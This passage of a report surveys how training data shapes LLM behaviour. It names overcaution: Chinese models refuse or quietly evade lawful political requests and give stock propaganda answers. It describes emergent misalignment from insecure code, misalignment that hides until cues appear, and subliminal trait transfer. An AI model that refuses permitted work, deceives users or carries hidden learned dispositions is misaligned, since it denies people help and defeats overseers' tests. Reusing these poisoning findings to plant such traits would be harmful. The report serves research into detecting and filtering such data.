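The Supreme Court study found no significant correlation with the models' post-training data. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Liu and colleagues' results, because they trained their models directly on the questions they tested, whereas ordinary post-training data may contain little about the 32 legal disputes in the Supreme Court study.

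A correlation also can't show whether a model amplifies the opinions in its data. Suppose a dataset scores 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 on three issues, and a model trained on it scores 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9. The correlation is 1, even though the model's opinions are three times as strong as those in its data.

Ceron and colleagues conclude that differences in curation have only a limited effect on a dataset's overall political content. Ordinary filters, which select for quality, language or safety, don't seem to turn a left-leaning crawl into a right-leaning dataset. The finding is weaker evidence about filters that select for political opinion. Even the differences between existing datasets aren't trivial. Left-leaning documents make up 62% of the political text in Olmo 3's midtraining data and 72% in Pythia's pretraining data. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, a change of that size in the opinion examples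 could shift a model's answers considerably, though a web page probably affects a model's opinions less than a direct answer to a survey question.

### Reward models with values of their own

A developer who balances the opinions in post-training data still has to consider the reward model, which scores a model's answers during reinforcement learning. Developers usually build a reward model by training an existing language model on people's preferences between pairs of answers. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) examines whether the reward model reflects only those preferences or also the language model it was built from.

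The researchers gave reward models a prompt and had them score every word or piece of a word in their vocabulary as a response. They then used word lists from psychology to identify the values expressed by the highest-scoring ones. Reward models built on Llama favoured different values from those built on Gemma, Google's family of open models. The differences remained when the researchers trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma, using the same amount of preference data from the same source. They traced the differences to the probabilities that the original pretrained models gave to different words.

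Scores for single words may not predict how a reward model judges whole political arguments, and the study doesn't show that either family favours a party. But the result means that identical preference data can produce reward models with different values. Even if a developer balanced the opinions in the preference data, the reward model could still score one side's answers higher, and the developer would have to test it to find out.

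## Screening fine-tuning data for harmful lessons

Balancing the opinions in post-training data works only if a classifier can tell what each example will teach. Some fine-tuning data expresses no opinion and contains nothing a safety filter would normally flag, yet models trained on it start to behave badly. These false negatives are hard to fix because even a classifier that reads each example very accurately may miss the problem.

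### Emergent misalignment

The best-known case is from *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, in which Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks. Every answer in the training data was code with a security flaw that the answer didn't mention. The resulting model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers 20% of the time to questions that had nothing to do with code, while the original model never did. Some answers praised Nazi ideology or claimed that AI should enslave humans. This spread of misalignment from a narrow task to unrelated questions is called emergent misalignment. With GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model, the rate of misaligned answers was about 50%.

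Training on secure code did not have this effect. Neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach others about security. The two insecure datasets contained the same answers, so a classifier that looked only at the answers would score them equally. Betley and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the intent the examples imply. A model trained on examples of an assistant secretly giving people unsafe code may learn the assistant's bad character as well as the code.

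A scanner for security flaws would catch this dataset, but a developer would need to know in advance that flawed code can affect a model's answers about marriage or politics. Other researchers have produced emergent misalignment with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous tips for extreme sports. *Position* (2026) reports a weaker effect from data with no malicious content. After fine-tuning on examples of aesthetic preferences, 5.9% of a model's coherent answers counted as misaligned. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) identifies examples in Tulu, a public post-training dataset, that weaken a model's safety, although nobody had planted them.

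### How much flawed data it takes

In practice, flawed examples usually make up a small part of a much larger dataset. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations in various proportions. This seemed to solve the problem on the usual test questions, where GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time even when 90% of the data was insecure code.

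The misalignment came back when the prompts resembled the training data. GPT-4o trained on data that was 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22% of the time when told to format its answer as Python code. Some misalignment remained when insecure code made up only 5% of the data. Dubiński and colleagues also trained models on insecure code first and then on up to 10,000 examples of good behaviour. These models could also pass the usual test and still misbehave when the prompt contained cues from the code. A developer who only asks ordinary questions could therefore miss the problem.

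Mixing in ordinary data doesn't always hide the effect. In *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 ordinary conversations. The resulting model gave misaligned answers to 19% of the usual questions. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found that the subject of the bad advice mattered far more than whether the data included unrelated conversations.

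A few hundred flawed examples can also be enough to misalign a model. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) trained an Olmo 3 model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, and about 45% of its answers to the test questions were misaligned. Training on a random 5% of the examples, about 300, had roughly the same effect, while training on 1% had little. So if a dataset contained only this bad advice, a filter that caught 95% of it might not help. The remaining examples would probably do less damage in a large, mostly harmless dataset, but Dubiński and colleagues' results suggest that some of the damage could still appear in certain contexts.

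### Predicting misalignment from the data

Developers usually discover such problems by testing a model after training it. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to predict them before training. Their benchmark has more than 5,000 questions covering 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and sycophancy. Each question is whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset would make one kind of misbehaviour more common.

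The datasets include harmless questions and answers, examples with one narrow flaw (such as overconfident financial forecasts), and real post-training data with different shares of flawed examples mixed in. Each forecasting question is about whether fine-tuning on a dataset will cause a particular kind of misbehaviour. To find the right answer, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the dataset and gave it 200 multiple-choice questions about that misbehaviour. They counted the problem as real only if misaligned answers rose by a statistically significant amount and by more than they normally do after harmless fine-tuning.

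Their forecaster combines four signals:

- how often this kind of misbehaviour emerged in earlier training runs (r);
- how consistently the dataset pushes a model towards it (c);
- how strongly the dataset pushes a model towards any of the 16 kinds of misbehaviour (s);
- how often the model already chose the misaligned answers before fine-tuning (m).

The second and third signals come from reading the data. A language model samples 100 to 200 of a dataset's 1,000 examples and writes a short report on any harmful patterns. A second language model uses the report to score the dataset for each kind of misbehaviour, and s is the highest of those scores. A logistic regression then estimates the probability p that the problem will emerge:

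log(p / (1 − p)) = −1.97 + 0.96r − 0.50c + 2.40s − 0.19m.

Each signal is on a scale where 0 is average and 1 is one standard deviation above average. If all four are average, p is about 12%. Raising both c and s to 1 increases p to about 48%. The signals c and s nearly always rise together, because s is the maximum of the c scores, and the forecaster works equally well without c. The negative weight on c therefore doesn't mean that a consistent push towards deception makes deception less likely.

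Chen and colleagues tested the forecaster on the five most capable models and on datasets that it had not trained on. They report an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.80. This is the probability that the forecaster scored a randomly chosen case in which the misbehaviour emerged higher than a randomly chosen case in which it didn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Leading language models that read 100 training examples and gave a probability directly scored between 0.48 and 0.65.

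Much of this gap reflects the information each forecaster had. Some kinds of misbehaviour emerge far more often than others, so the first signal alone has an AUROC of 0.71 even though it ignores the dataset. When Chen and colleagues gave all four signals to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, its AUROC was 0.785, but its probabilities were less accurate than the logistic regression's.

But the first signal can't help a developer choose between datasets, because it is the same for all of them. Within any one kind of misbehaviour, it does no better than guessing. Adding the model's earlier answers raises the average AUROC within each kind to 0.70, and adding the two signals from reading the data raises it to 0.79. So reading the data helps, even when each example looks acceptable. The forecaster is much less useful for predicting which models will react badly to a given dataset, since only the fourth signal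 differs between models.

### Filtering data that had passed moderation

Chen and colleagues then used the forecasts to decide which examples to delete. In each round, the forecaster predicts which kinds of misbehaviour are likely to emerge, and a language model deletes examples that show them. They first tried this on 1,000 examples, half of them harmless, a quarter sycophantic business advice and a quarter deliberately poor help with coding. One classifier caught 2% of the poor coding help without the forecasts and 21% with them. The original instructions described sycophancy better than poor effort, and more neutral instructions raised the figure to 9% without the forecasts.

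The more realistic test used 1,000 conversations from UltraChat, a public collection of general chatbot conversations, all of which had already passed OpenAI's content filter for fine-tuning data. The forecast-based filter deleted 244 of them. For comparison, Chen and colleagues deleted 244 at random instead. The table shows how much fine-tuning raised the share of misaligned answers on the multiple-choice questions, in percentage points, averaged over 15 kinds of misbehaviour.

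| Model | No filtering | Forecast-based filtering | Random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.05 | 0.92 | 4.08 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.71 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.02 or less | 0.02 or less | 0.02 or less |

Filtering reduced misalignment in the three models that had a measurable amount of it. It did better than random deletion in two of them and worse in GPT-4.1, and Chen and colleagues don't know why. Most of the differences are tiny. Chen and colleagues say elsewhere that half a percentage point is too small to matter for behaviour, and only the reduction for Qwen3.5-4B is clearly larger than that.

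Deleting a random quarter of the data doubled the misalignment of Qwen3.5-4B, though it should have made little difference. This suggests that the results may vary a lot between training runs, but the published error bars cover only variation between test questions.

Chen and colleagues also used Petri, Anthropic's automated auditing tool, to see how GPT-4.1 behaved in long conversations. Another model talked to it for up to 30 turns and then rated how concerning its behaviour was, from 1 to 10. Over 1,500 conversations per version, the average rating was 2.82 before fine-tuning, 2.95 after fine-tuning on the unfiltered data and 2.91 after fine-tuning on the filtered data. The last two averages are too close to show any benefit from filtering.

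UltraChat may have contained little harmful data to remove. When Chen and colleagues replaced 10% of its conversations with sycophantic business advice, their filter cut misalignment on the multiple-choice questions by 26% in one model and 59% in another. For now, the method looks more useful for finding a bad batch of data than for improving data that is already fairly clean.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

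Reading the data more carefully won't catch every harmful lesson. In 2025, Alex Cloud and other researchers described subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the output never mentions it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu et al., 2026) describes the basic experiment. A teacher model with a strong liking for cats continues sequences of numbers. The researchers remove every answer that contains anything except numbers and train a student model on the rest. The student then names cats more often than before when asked for its favourite animal.

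*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) reports that small models picked up some of a teacher model's trait just from how often the teacher wrote each number. This pattern exists only across many examples, so a person or content classifier that judges them one at a time won't see it. The student models in Liu and colleagues' study may have picked up political preferences from mathematics solutions in a similar way.

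The effect is much stronger when the teacher and student come from the same original model. Tang and colleagues measured how much more likely students became to name the teacher's favourite animal. When both models started as the same version of Pythia, a family of small open models, 97% of students exceeded every comparison student trained on an unbiased teacher's numbers, and the median gain among them was 35 percentage points. When one model was a Pythia and the other an OLMo, 14% did so, with a median gain of 2.5 points. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer between larger OLMo and Qwen models. Transfer therefore doesn't require a shared origin, but the risk seems much lower without one.

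Researchers disagree about how much this matters outside the laboratory. Nief and colleagues found the effect only with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on instead of the model's own weights, and it usually disappeared when the instructions in the test differed from those in training. But Tang and colleagues found it when they trained all the weights of a very small model. Most of these experiments also concern harmless preferences, such as a liking for owls, and strong transfer of those doesn't show that a complicated political outlook would transfer as easily.

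Developers should record which model wrote each example, since the text may not reveal it. They could then avoid training on answers from a closely related model with known problems, even if the answers look harmless.

### Tracing behaviour back to its source

Another approach starts from a model's bad behaviour and looks for the training examples that caused it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls this training data attribution. Some methods search the training data for text that matches the model's output. Gradient-based methods, such as the influence functions in IF-Guide, can identify influential examples that look nothing like the output.

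*Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, uses a model's internal activity instead. Its test case was an unintended problem in OLMo 2. After supervised fine-tuning, the model refused harmful requests that came with a formatting instruction, such as a word limit, but after DPO it often complied with them.

Goodfire collected 150 such requests and compared the internal activity for the harmful answer with the activity for the earlier refusal. The average difference is a direction v that represents the change in behaviour. Each DPO example has a direction too, d = a(accepted) − a(rejected), where a is the average internal activity for an answer. The score is the cosine similarity of the two directions:

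score = (v · d) / (|v| |d|).

A score near 1 means that the example pushes the model in the same direction as the bad behaviour.

Goodfire removed the 30,000 highest-scoring of the 378,000 examples and repeated the DPO training, which reduced harmful answers by 63%. When it instead swapped the accepted and rejected answers in the top-scoring examples, harmful answers fell by 78%. In many of those examples, the accepted answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one refused, so the labels were probably wrong. Twenty language models had written the answers, and removing everything from the four worst models reduced harmful answers by 84%, which is another reason to record where data comes from.

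Scoring the whole dataset cost about $30 with the probe, $320 with a gradient-based method and $500 with a language model that rated the toxicity of each answer. The probe worked best when Goodfire removed many examples, but both alternatives did better when it removed the fewest. The $30 excludes the cost of building the probe. More importantly, a developer can use this method only after training a model that misbehaves and noticing the misbehaviour.

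Rosser and Lee compared the methods on their mixture of risky financial advice and ordinary conversations, where they knew which examples were bad. They used each method to pick 6,000 of the 12,000 examples to remove.

| Method | Bad examples removed | Misaligned answers after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| No removal | none | 18.7% |
| Random choice | 50% | 13.9% |
| Gradient-based method | 71% | 12.2% |
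| Activity differences, based on Goodfire's method | 68% | 6.1% |
| Classifier trained on internal activity | 76% | 2.7% |
| Language model that reads the text | 97% | 0.0% |

Reading the text worked best here because the risky advice is easy to recognise. It works less well when every example is bad and the developer wants to know which ones do the most damage. Paulo and colleagues compared ways of choosing which 20% of their bad career advice to remove. Removing the examples that WildGuard, a safety classifier, rated most harmful did not significantly change the rate of misaligned answers. The rate fell from 45% to 40% when they instead removed the examples with the highest influence scores, a gradient-based measure.

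Paulo and colleagues also tried a mixture of good and bad advice. WildGuard told the two apart almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.9998, compared with 0.92 for the influence scores, but this did not make it the better filter. The researchers report in one place that filtering with either method changed misalignment about equally, and in another that the influence scores filtered better.

Influence scores also depend on the model. Paulo and colleagues found that one model's scores helped to filter data for another, but not as much as the second model's own scores did. The scores can be used to do harm, too. Removing the 20% of examples with the *lowest* influence raised misalignment to almost 55%.

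Methods based on internal activity can be fast enough for routine use. *Concept Influence* (2026) reports that simple versions are more than ten times as fast as ordinary influence functions and work about as well. A model trained on the safest 5% of a public set of assistant conversations was as capable as one trained on the whole set, but scored much lower for malicious behaviour.

### Behaviour that filtering barely changes

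All these methods assume that some identifiable part of the data causes the behaviour. Rosser and Lee tested this with seven habits that Olmo 3 shows after supervised fine-tuning, including refusing harmful requests, presenting both sides of an issue, leaning towards liberal answers and telling users that their feelings are valid. They used each method to find the examples most responsible for a habit, removed 10% or 25% of the data, and retrained the model. For every habit except refusal, this generally worked no better than removing the same number of examples at random.

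Only about 0.2% of the examples contained a phrase like "your feelings are valid", yet removing the top 10% of examples did not make the model use such phrases less. Training only on coding problems also brought out most of the habits, though some were weaker and refusal did not increase. Rosser and Lee suspect that the model had already learned the character of a typical assistant during midtraining, and that almost any fine-tuning on assistant answers brings it out. Filtering worked somewhat better when they started from a model without midtraining, which supports this explanation.

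These experiments used about 1% of Olmo 3's fine-tuning data and trained only a LoRA adapter, so the results may differ at full scale. But they fit Ceron and colleagues' finding that Olmo 3's base model already leaned in the same political direction as later versions. If a model's political lean comes mostly from earlier training, removing left-leaning answers from the post-training data may do little to change it. Adding balanced answers, as Liu and colleagues did, may work better.

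## Chinese training-data standards and a model retrained against them

In China, the government has written much of the specification for what classifiers should look for, whereas developers and researchers decided this for themselves in the cases so far. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) is a national standard, numbered GB/T 45654-2025, that took effect on November 1, 2025. It applies to companies that offer generated text, images, audio or video to the public. State institutes drafted it with universities and some of the companies it applies to, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek.

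The standard sets rules for the training data, the model's answers and the filters on the running service. When a Chinese model avoids a subject, any of the three could be the cause.

### The final text of GB/T 45654

Before collecting from a data source, a provider must inspect a random sample of it. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", it may not collect from that source. After collection, it must sample the data again and apply the same limit. The often-quoted 5% limit is in the final text, but it applies to each source, not to the finished dataset.

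This limit can exclude much more than the objectionable text. Suppose a foreign news site has 10,000 articles, and 600 of them count as illegal and unhealthy. That is 6%, which is over the 5% limit, so the provider can't use the other 9,400 articles either. But a "source" can be a website, a data supplier or a whole open-source dataset. The same site might be allowed as part of a large web crawl that is under 5% overall, so how a source is defined could matter as much as the limit.

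Providers must also combine foreign data "reasonably" with domestic data, though the standard gives no ratio. Foreign data here includes anything from Hong Kong, Macao or Taiwan.

All the data must then go through a filter, which can use keywords, classification models or human spot checks. The table lists the main tests of the data and the model. The 5% and 90% limits are in the body of the standard, and the others are in an appendix of reference methods.

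| What the provider tests | Sample | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Each data source | Random, no fixed size | At most 5% illegal and unhealthy |
| Training data, checked by people | At least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | At least 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| The model's answers | At least 1,000 test questions | At least 90% acceptable |
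| Questions the model should refuse | At least 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | At least 300 | At most 5% refused |

The software check requires a higher pass rate but is probably easier to pass, because a provider can filter the data with the same keywords and classifiers it uses for the check. If it does, the check mostly confirms that the filter ran.

Neither check of the training data measures how much harmless text the filter removed. A provider could delete half its harmless documents by mistake and still pass, so a provider worried about failing has a reason to set a low threshold for removing text. The pass rates also allow a fair amount of unacceptable text. A dataset of 100 million documents could pass the human check with 4 million unacceptable ones, which could include many accounts of any well-known event. O'Brien and colleagues needed a filter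 with very high recall to keep a subject out of a model, and these pass rates don't require that for any single subject.

The standard lists 31 risks, and the first 29 define what is illegal and unhealthy in training data. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", such as inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image, undermining national unity, and promoting terrorism, ethnic hatred or pornography. Nine concern discrimination, for example by ethnicity, gender, age or health. Five are commercial, such as infringing copyright or revealing trade secrets, and seven concern other people's rights, such as privacy and reputation. Spreading false and harmful information is listed separately from harming the national image, so an accurate report could presumably still count as harming the national image.

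A provider can't pass by having its model refuse every question about China, because the questions that the model should answer have to cover China's political system, image, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. The answers must still avoid the listed risks, so a model does better on the tests by giving an acceptable account of a sensitive subject than by refusing to discuss it.

### The draft of GB/T 45652

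A companion standard, GB/T 45652, covers only pretraining and fine-tuning data. China issued the final version in April 2025, but Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which translated both standards, had not found a public copy of the full text by November 2025. The details here come from the draft, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Safety Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-Training and Fine-Tuning Data* (2024), and may differ from the final version.

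The draft describes a library of at least 10,000 keywords, which the provider should update at least once a week. The library must include at least 200 keywords for each of the eight risks under socialist core values and 100 for each of the nine kinds of discrimination. Those minimums add up to 2,500, so the provider can choose most of the keywords freely. Classification models must cover all 29 risks, the same ones as in the final GB/T 45654. The draft sets no minimum accuracy for these models. The provider checks the filtered data, with the same sample sizes and pass rates as in GB/T 45654.

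The final GB/T 45654 has the same numbers for keywords, but only as a reference method. The draft of GB/T 45652 includes them in its requirements.

The draft is stricter about text written by AI. For ordinary pretraining data, providers must take steps to keep the model from generating risky content, such as "adequately" filtering out text they identified as risky. For AI-written fine-tuning data, they must filter out all such text. They must also record which version of which model wrote each example, and the source of all other documents. These records would help a developer trace an unwanted behavior to the model whose text introduced it.

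### The reasons for the rules and the doubts about them

The introduction to GB/T 45654 argues that generative AI has created many new security risks and urgently needs a safety baseline. The standard is aimed mainly at services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. Many of its categories would be uncontroversial elsewhere. Western developers also filter out pornography, private information and abuse of minorities, though they seldom publish their criteria in this much detail.

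The main criticism is that the standards treat political control as a kind of safety. CSET's note describes part of the draft as censorship of content that criticises Communist Party rule or portrays China unfavourably. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, see the rules on generative AI as an extension of existing internet censorship, in which the government sets the limits and companies enforce them. A company that isn't sure what harms the national image can protect itself by removing more than the rules require.

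It is hard to tell how closely companies follow the standards. In its note on the final GB/T 45654, CSET doubts that regulators can enforce the stricter parts, because Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly. But the standard supports legally binding rules. The Interim Measures of 2023 require a service that can influence public opinion to undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China before release. Pan and Xu report that 238 services completed this filing in 2024.

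They also cite an account of the regulator's audits, which focused on how models answered politically sensitive questions. That focus gives companies more reason to worry about their models' answers than about their training data. But the regulator pays some attention to data too. After a 2025 campaign, it reported that the developer BaiChuan had stopped using questionable sources and tightened its rules for collecting web pages. The report doesn't show how much text BaiChuan dropped or what the text was about.

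### What Chinese models refuse

Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics, 100 times each. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan's model refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek's about 36%, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. None of the American models refused more than 2.8% of the time. Some Chinese models also gave false answers. One described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons.

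A high refusal rate could come from general caution, so Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, set each of 72 requests in China, in a foreign democracy and in an invented place. The requests asked for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, and the three versions of each differed only in the city names and the word for the government. The table shows how often four Chinese and four American models refused the English versions.

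| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in an invented place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| American | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

General caution can't explain these gaps, because Kimi, a Chinese model, gave a practical plan for organising a petition in a Canadian city but declined to do so for Chinese cities and pointed the user to official channels. The American models also refused more often when the request concerned China. Organising a petition in China may carry more risk for the user, which could explain some of the refusals by both Chinese and American models.

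The Chinese models refused 60% of requests for help in organising people, compared with 33% of requests that only expressed an opinion. The gap was about as large for requests that supported the government, at 54% for organising and 24% for opinion. Similarly, earlier research found that censors on Chinese social media removed calls for collective action more consistently than criticism. But the models also refused 42% of requests that criticised the government without organising anyone. In a separate test, three of the four models correctly recognised such criticism as harmless, in the sense that it didn't organise anyone, 95% of the time. They could therefore tell criticism from organising, but often refused the criticism anyway.

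Counting refusals alone misses part of the effect. When Liu, Yu and colleagues asked in Chinese, 23% of the answers avoided the request without openly refusing it, compared with 2% in English. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) reports a similar change in models that handle both images and text. The limit on refusals in GB/T 45654 would encourage this indirect avoidance, though neither study shows that the limit caused it.

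### Data, answers or the running service

A filter on the running service is the easiest of the three to identify, because it disappears when someone downloads the model and runs it on their own computer. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) describes asking DeepSeek's R1 model about 646 sensitive topics through the company's own service. Some questions returned the error message "Content Exists Risk" instead of an answer, which suggests that a separate filter blocked them.

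In *R1dacted*, Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) found a clearer case in Alibaba's QwQ-32B. They ran the model themselves on 10,030 questions about subjects sensitive in China, and it clearly refused only 13. Alibaba's web version of the same model was much stricter. Liu, Yu and colleagues counted blocks by content filters as refusals, so their 86% can't be attributed to the models alone.

The downloadable version of R1 censors all 10,030 questions. To find them, Naseh and colleagues took topics from an archive of articles deleted from the Chinese internet and collected questions about those topics from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o. They dropped any question that one of three American models judged unsafe, which excluded requests that most models would refuse anyway. R1 openly refused only 2.7% of the remaining questions that it censored. It answered the rest with stock praise of China,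 without the written reasoning it normally produces first.

The researchers chose these questions because they were censored, so the results don't measure how often R1 censors in general. A second set, with 30 new questions on each of 96 topics, measures how often it censors on sensitive subjects. R1 censored every question on 66 of the topics. The lowest rate was 67%, for the Great Leap Forward.

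Most of R1's censorship seems to come from answer training rather than from the filtering of pretraining data. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), DeepSeek built R1 from the base model of DeepSeek-V3, so the two models share their pretraining. Yet V3 censored only 13% of the 10,030 questions. Part of that gap exists because the questions were chosen for being censored by R1, so any other model would probably score lower on them. But this selection is unlikely to explain most of the gap, because R1 censored nearly all of the second set.

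R1 also retained a good deal of information about the censored subjects. When Naseh and colleagues got it to reason about the questions first, it answered nearly all of them fully. It could not have done this if a filter had kept the facts out of its training data. R1 also summarised and translated deleted articles without any sign of censorship, though this is weaker evidence because the prompt contained the text.

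It is unclear which stage of answer training produced the stock answers. DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two rounds of supervised fine-tuning and two of reinforcement learning, the last partly meant to make the model more helpful and harmless. DeepSeek may have written the stock answers on purpose, or a classifier may have rewarded them. R1 came out months before GB/T 45654 took effect, so the final standard can't have caused its behaviour, but the Interim Measures already applied.

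The effect of filtering the pretraining data is the hardest to establish. Pan and Xu tried to rule out training data as the whole explanation by asking the same questions in English. If the gaps came from a censored Chinese-language web, the models should have refused far less in English. They did refuse less, but the difference between languages was much smaller than the difference between Chinese and American models. This is a reasonable test of the effect of what Chinese websites leave out, but a weaker test of a company's own filter, which may remove the same subjects in every language.

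The false answer about Liu Xiaobo might come from a model that had read little about him, but it could also come from one trained to avoid the subject. Filtering might also change how favourably a model describes the government without making it refuse anything. None of these audits compared matching models trained on filtered and unfiltered data, as Tice and colleagues did for writing about AI, which would be needed to separate the effects of filtering from those of training a model to avoid a subject.

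### Whether censorship survives distillation

DeepSeek also used about 800,000 examples produced with R1 to train six smaller models built on Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. Naseh and colleagues found that these models censored only 0.15% to 0.30% of the 10,030 questions. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) nevertheless cites their work as evidence that R1's censorship passes to models distilled from it.

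*Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* (Rager, Wendler and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence for that claim. It tested the largest of the six, a 70-billion-parameter model built on Llama. The model refused requests about Taiwan, human rights, protests and other subjects that are sensitive in China, while the original Llama refused none of these. The two studies used different questions and definitions of a refusal. Rager and colleagues had the model write six requests about each subject and counted the subject as refused if the model declined at least half the time. Neither study explains why the results differ so much.

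Naseh and colleagues showed that a few censored answers in the training data can pass censorship from one model to another. They fine-tuned a Qwen model on 1,000 reasoning examples and added some of R1's stock answers about Taiwan. With 10 added answers, the model censored 82% of new questions about Taiwan. With 30, it censored 95.5%. When the 10 answers were identical refusals, the rate was 98.5%. The model also began to censor other sensitive subjects, while its scores in mathematics and science barely fell. A distilled model's censorship may therefore depend on whether a few dozen such answers got into the training data. A developer who wants to avoid this censorship could use a topic classifier to look for them.

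### Perplexity's R1 1776

Perplexity, an American AI search company, used a topic classifier for the opposite purpose. In February 2025 it released R1 1776, a version of R1 that it had retrained to answer the questions R1 avoided.

Neowin's *Perplexity releases open-source R1 1776 reasoning model without China censorship* gives Perplexity's description of the method. Experts listed about 300 topics that the Chinese Communist Party censors. Perplexity then built a classifier to recognise these topics in several languages and ran it on questions from its users. It used only questions from users who had agreed to let the company train on them, and it removed personal information. It kept the 40,000 questions that the classifier flagged with high confidence and retrained R1 on answers to them.

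The classifier probably missed many questions that approached a topic indirectly, but its errors mattered less than the answers. The classifier determined which subjects the retraining covered, while the model learned what to say about them from the answers. Someone could use the same 300 topics and classifier but pair the 40,000 questions with refusals or Party slogans.

The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* reports that Perplexity found it hard to obtain accurate, well-reasoned answers and did not disclose where it got them. They could have come from human writers, another company's model or R1 itself, and each source would bring its own slant.

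*R1 1776*, Perplexity's documentation for the model, describes the company's own tests. Human annotators and language models judged how likely the model was to evade more than 1,000 questions or sanitise its answers to them. Perplexity reports that the retrained model was fully uncensored and matched the original's scores in mathematics and reasoning.

Independent tests partly support this. Naseh and colleagues put all 10,030 of their questions to R1 1776 and found no censorship. They then compared its answers to 600 of the questions with the original R1's. Two OpenAI models judged the original's answer more accurate 58% and 62.5% of the time. In one example, R1 1776 wrongly described the dissident Qin Yongmin as a student leader in the 1989 Tiananmen protests and a co-author of Charter 08, a manifesto for democracy that Qin had only signed.

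This suggests that the retraining taught the model to answer confidently without always getting the facts right. If the judges are right, some of Perplexity's training answers may have contained errors, or the model may have learned to tell a familiar kind of story about dissidents. Users were not necessarily better off with the original model, which would normally have given them a stock answer.

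Rager and colleagues found a different weakness in a 70-billion-parameter version of R1 1776. At full precision, the model refused none of ten groups of topics that are sensitive in China. In an 8-bit version, which stores each weight less precisely to save memory, it refused all ten. Perplexity had tested the full-precision version, but its service had been running a compressed one like this. The company fixed the problem by April 8, 2025. Naseh and colleagues used the same service and saw no censorship, perhaps because they tested it after that date.

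Rounding the weights should barely change what a model does, so the retraining had probably covered up the old behaviour without removing it. Models that researchers trained first towards one party and then towards the other were similarly fragile. A developer who retrains a model to change its politics therefore needs to test the exact version that users will get.

### Who judged the answers neutral

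Perplexity describes R1 1776 as unbiased, but its published test measured whether the model evaded questions, and a direct answer can still be one-sided. The company chose the annotators, the instructions for the AI judges, and the experts who listed the topics. It has not disclosed who these people were or how they would have scored a frank answer slanted against China.

The retraining covered only topics that the Chinese government censors, so it did nothing about subjects that other governments or companies prefer to avoid. This is a sensible way to repair a known fault, but it doesn't make the whole model neutral. Training on thousands of answers about Chinese abuses might also make the model more critical of China in general.

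Naseh and colleagues tried to measure bias by comparing both models with OpenAI's o3-mini-high, which they treated as relatively unbiased on China. GPT-4.1 judged the original R1's answers closer to o3-mini-high's 70% of the time. But this measures agreement with one American company's model, as judged by another of that company's models.

No existing model is an obvious standard of neutrality. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) had 19 models describe 3,991 politically relevant people and measured how favourable the descriptions were. Models from different regions differed, and American models also differed from one another on progressive values.

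Readers could check many of Perplexity's answers against public evidence, which was one advantage over R1's. Whether soldiers killed protesters in Beijing in 1989 is a question of fact, and a model that answers it isn't taking sides merely because a government objects. Taiwan's proper status is partly a question of values, so a fair answer would set out the competing claims. Perplexity could have had reviewers with different views on China score answers to the two kinds of question separately, and published the training answers so that others could repeat the scoring.

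## United States and European rules on choosing classifiers

In the United States and the European Union, developers choose their own content classifiers. Neither jurisdiction has an equivalent of China's list of 31 risks that training data must avoid. US and EU rules mostly cover what developers must tell the public, regulators and customers, and a developer can follow all of them without revealing whose writing its classifiers remove.

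### The EU's public summary

The EU's AI Act requires anyone who offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, including an open-source one, to publish a summary of its training content. This requirement took effect on August 2, 2025, though models released before then have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out what the summary must contain. The summary must cover every stage of training, from pretraining to post-training.

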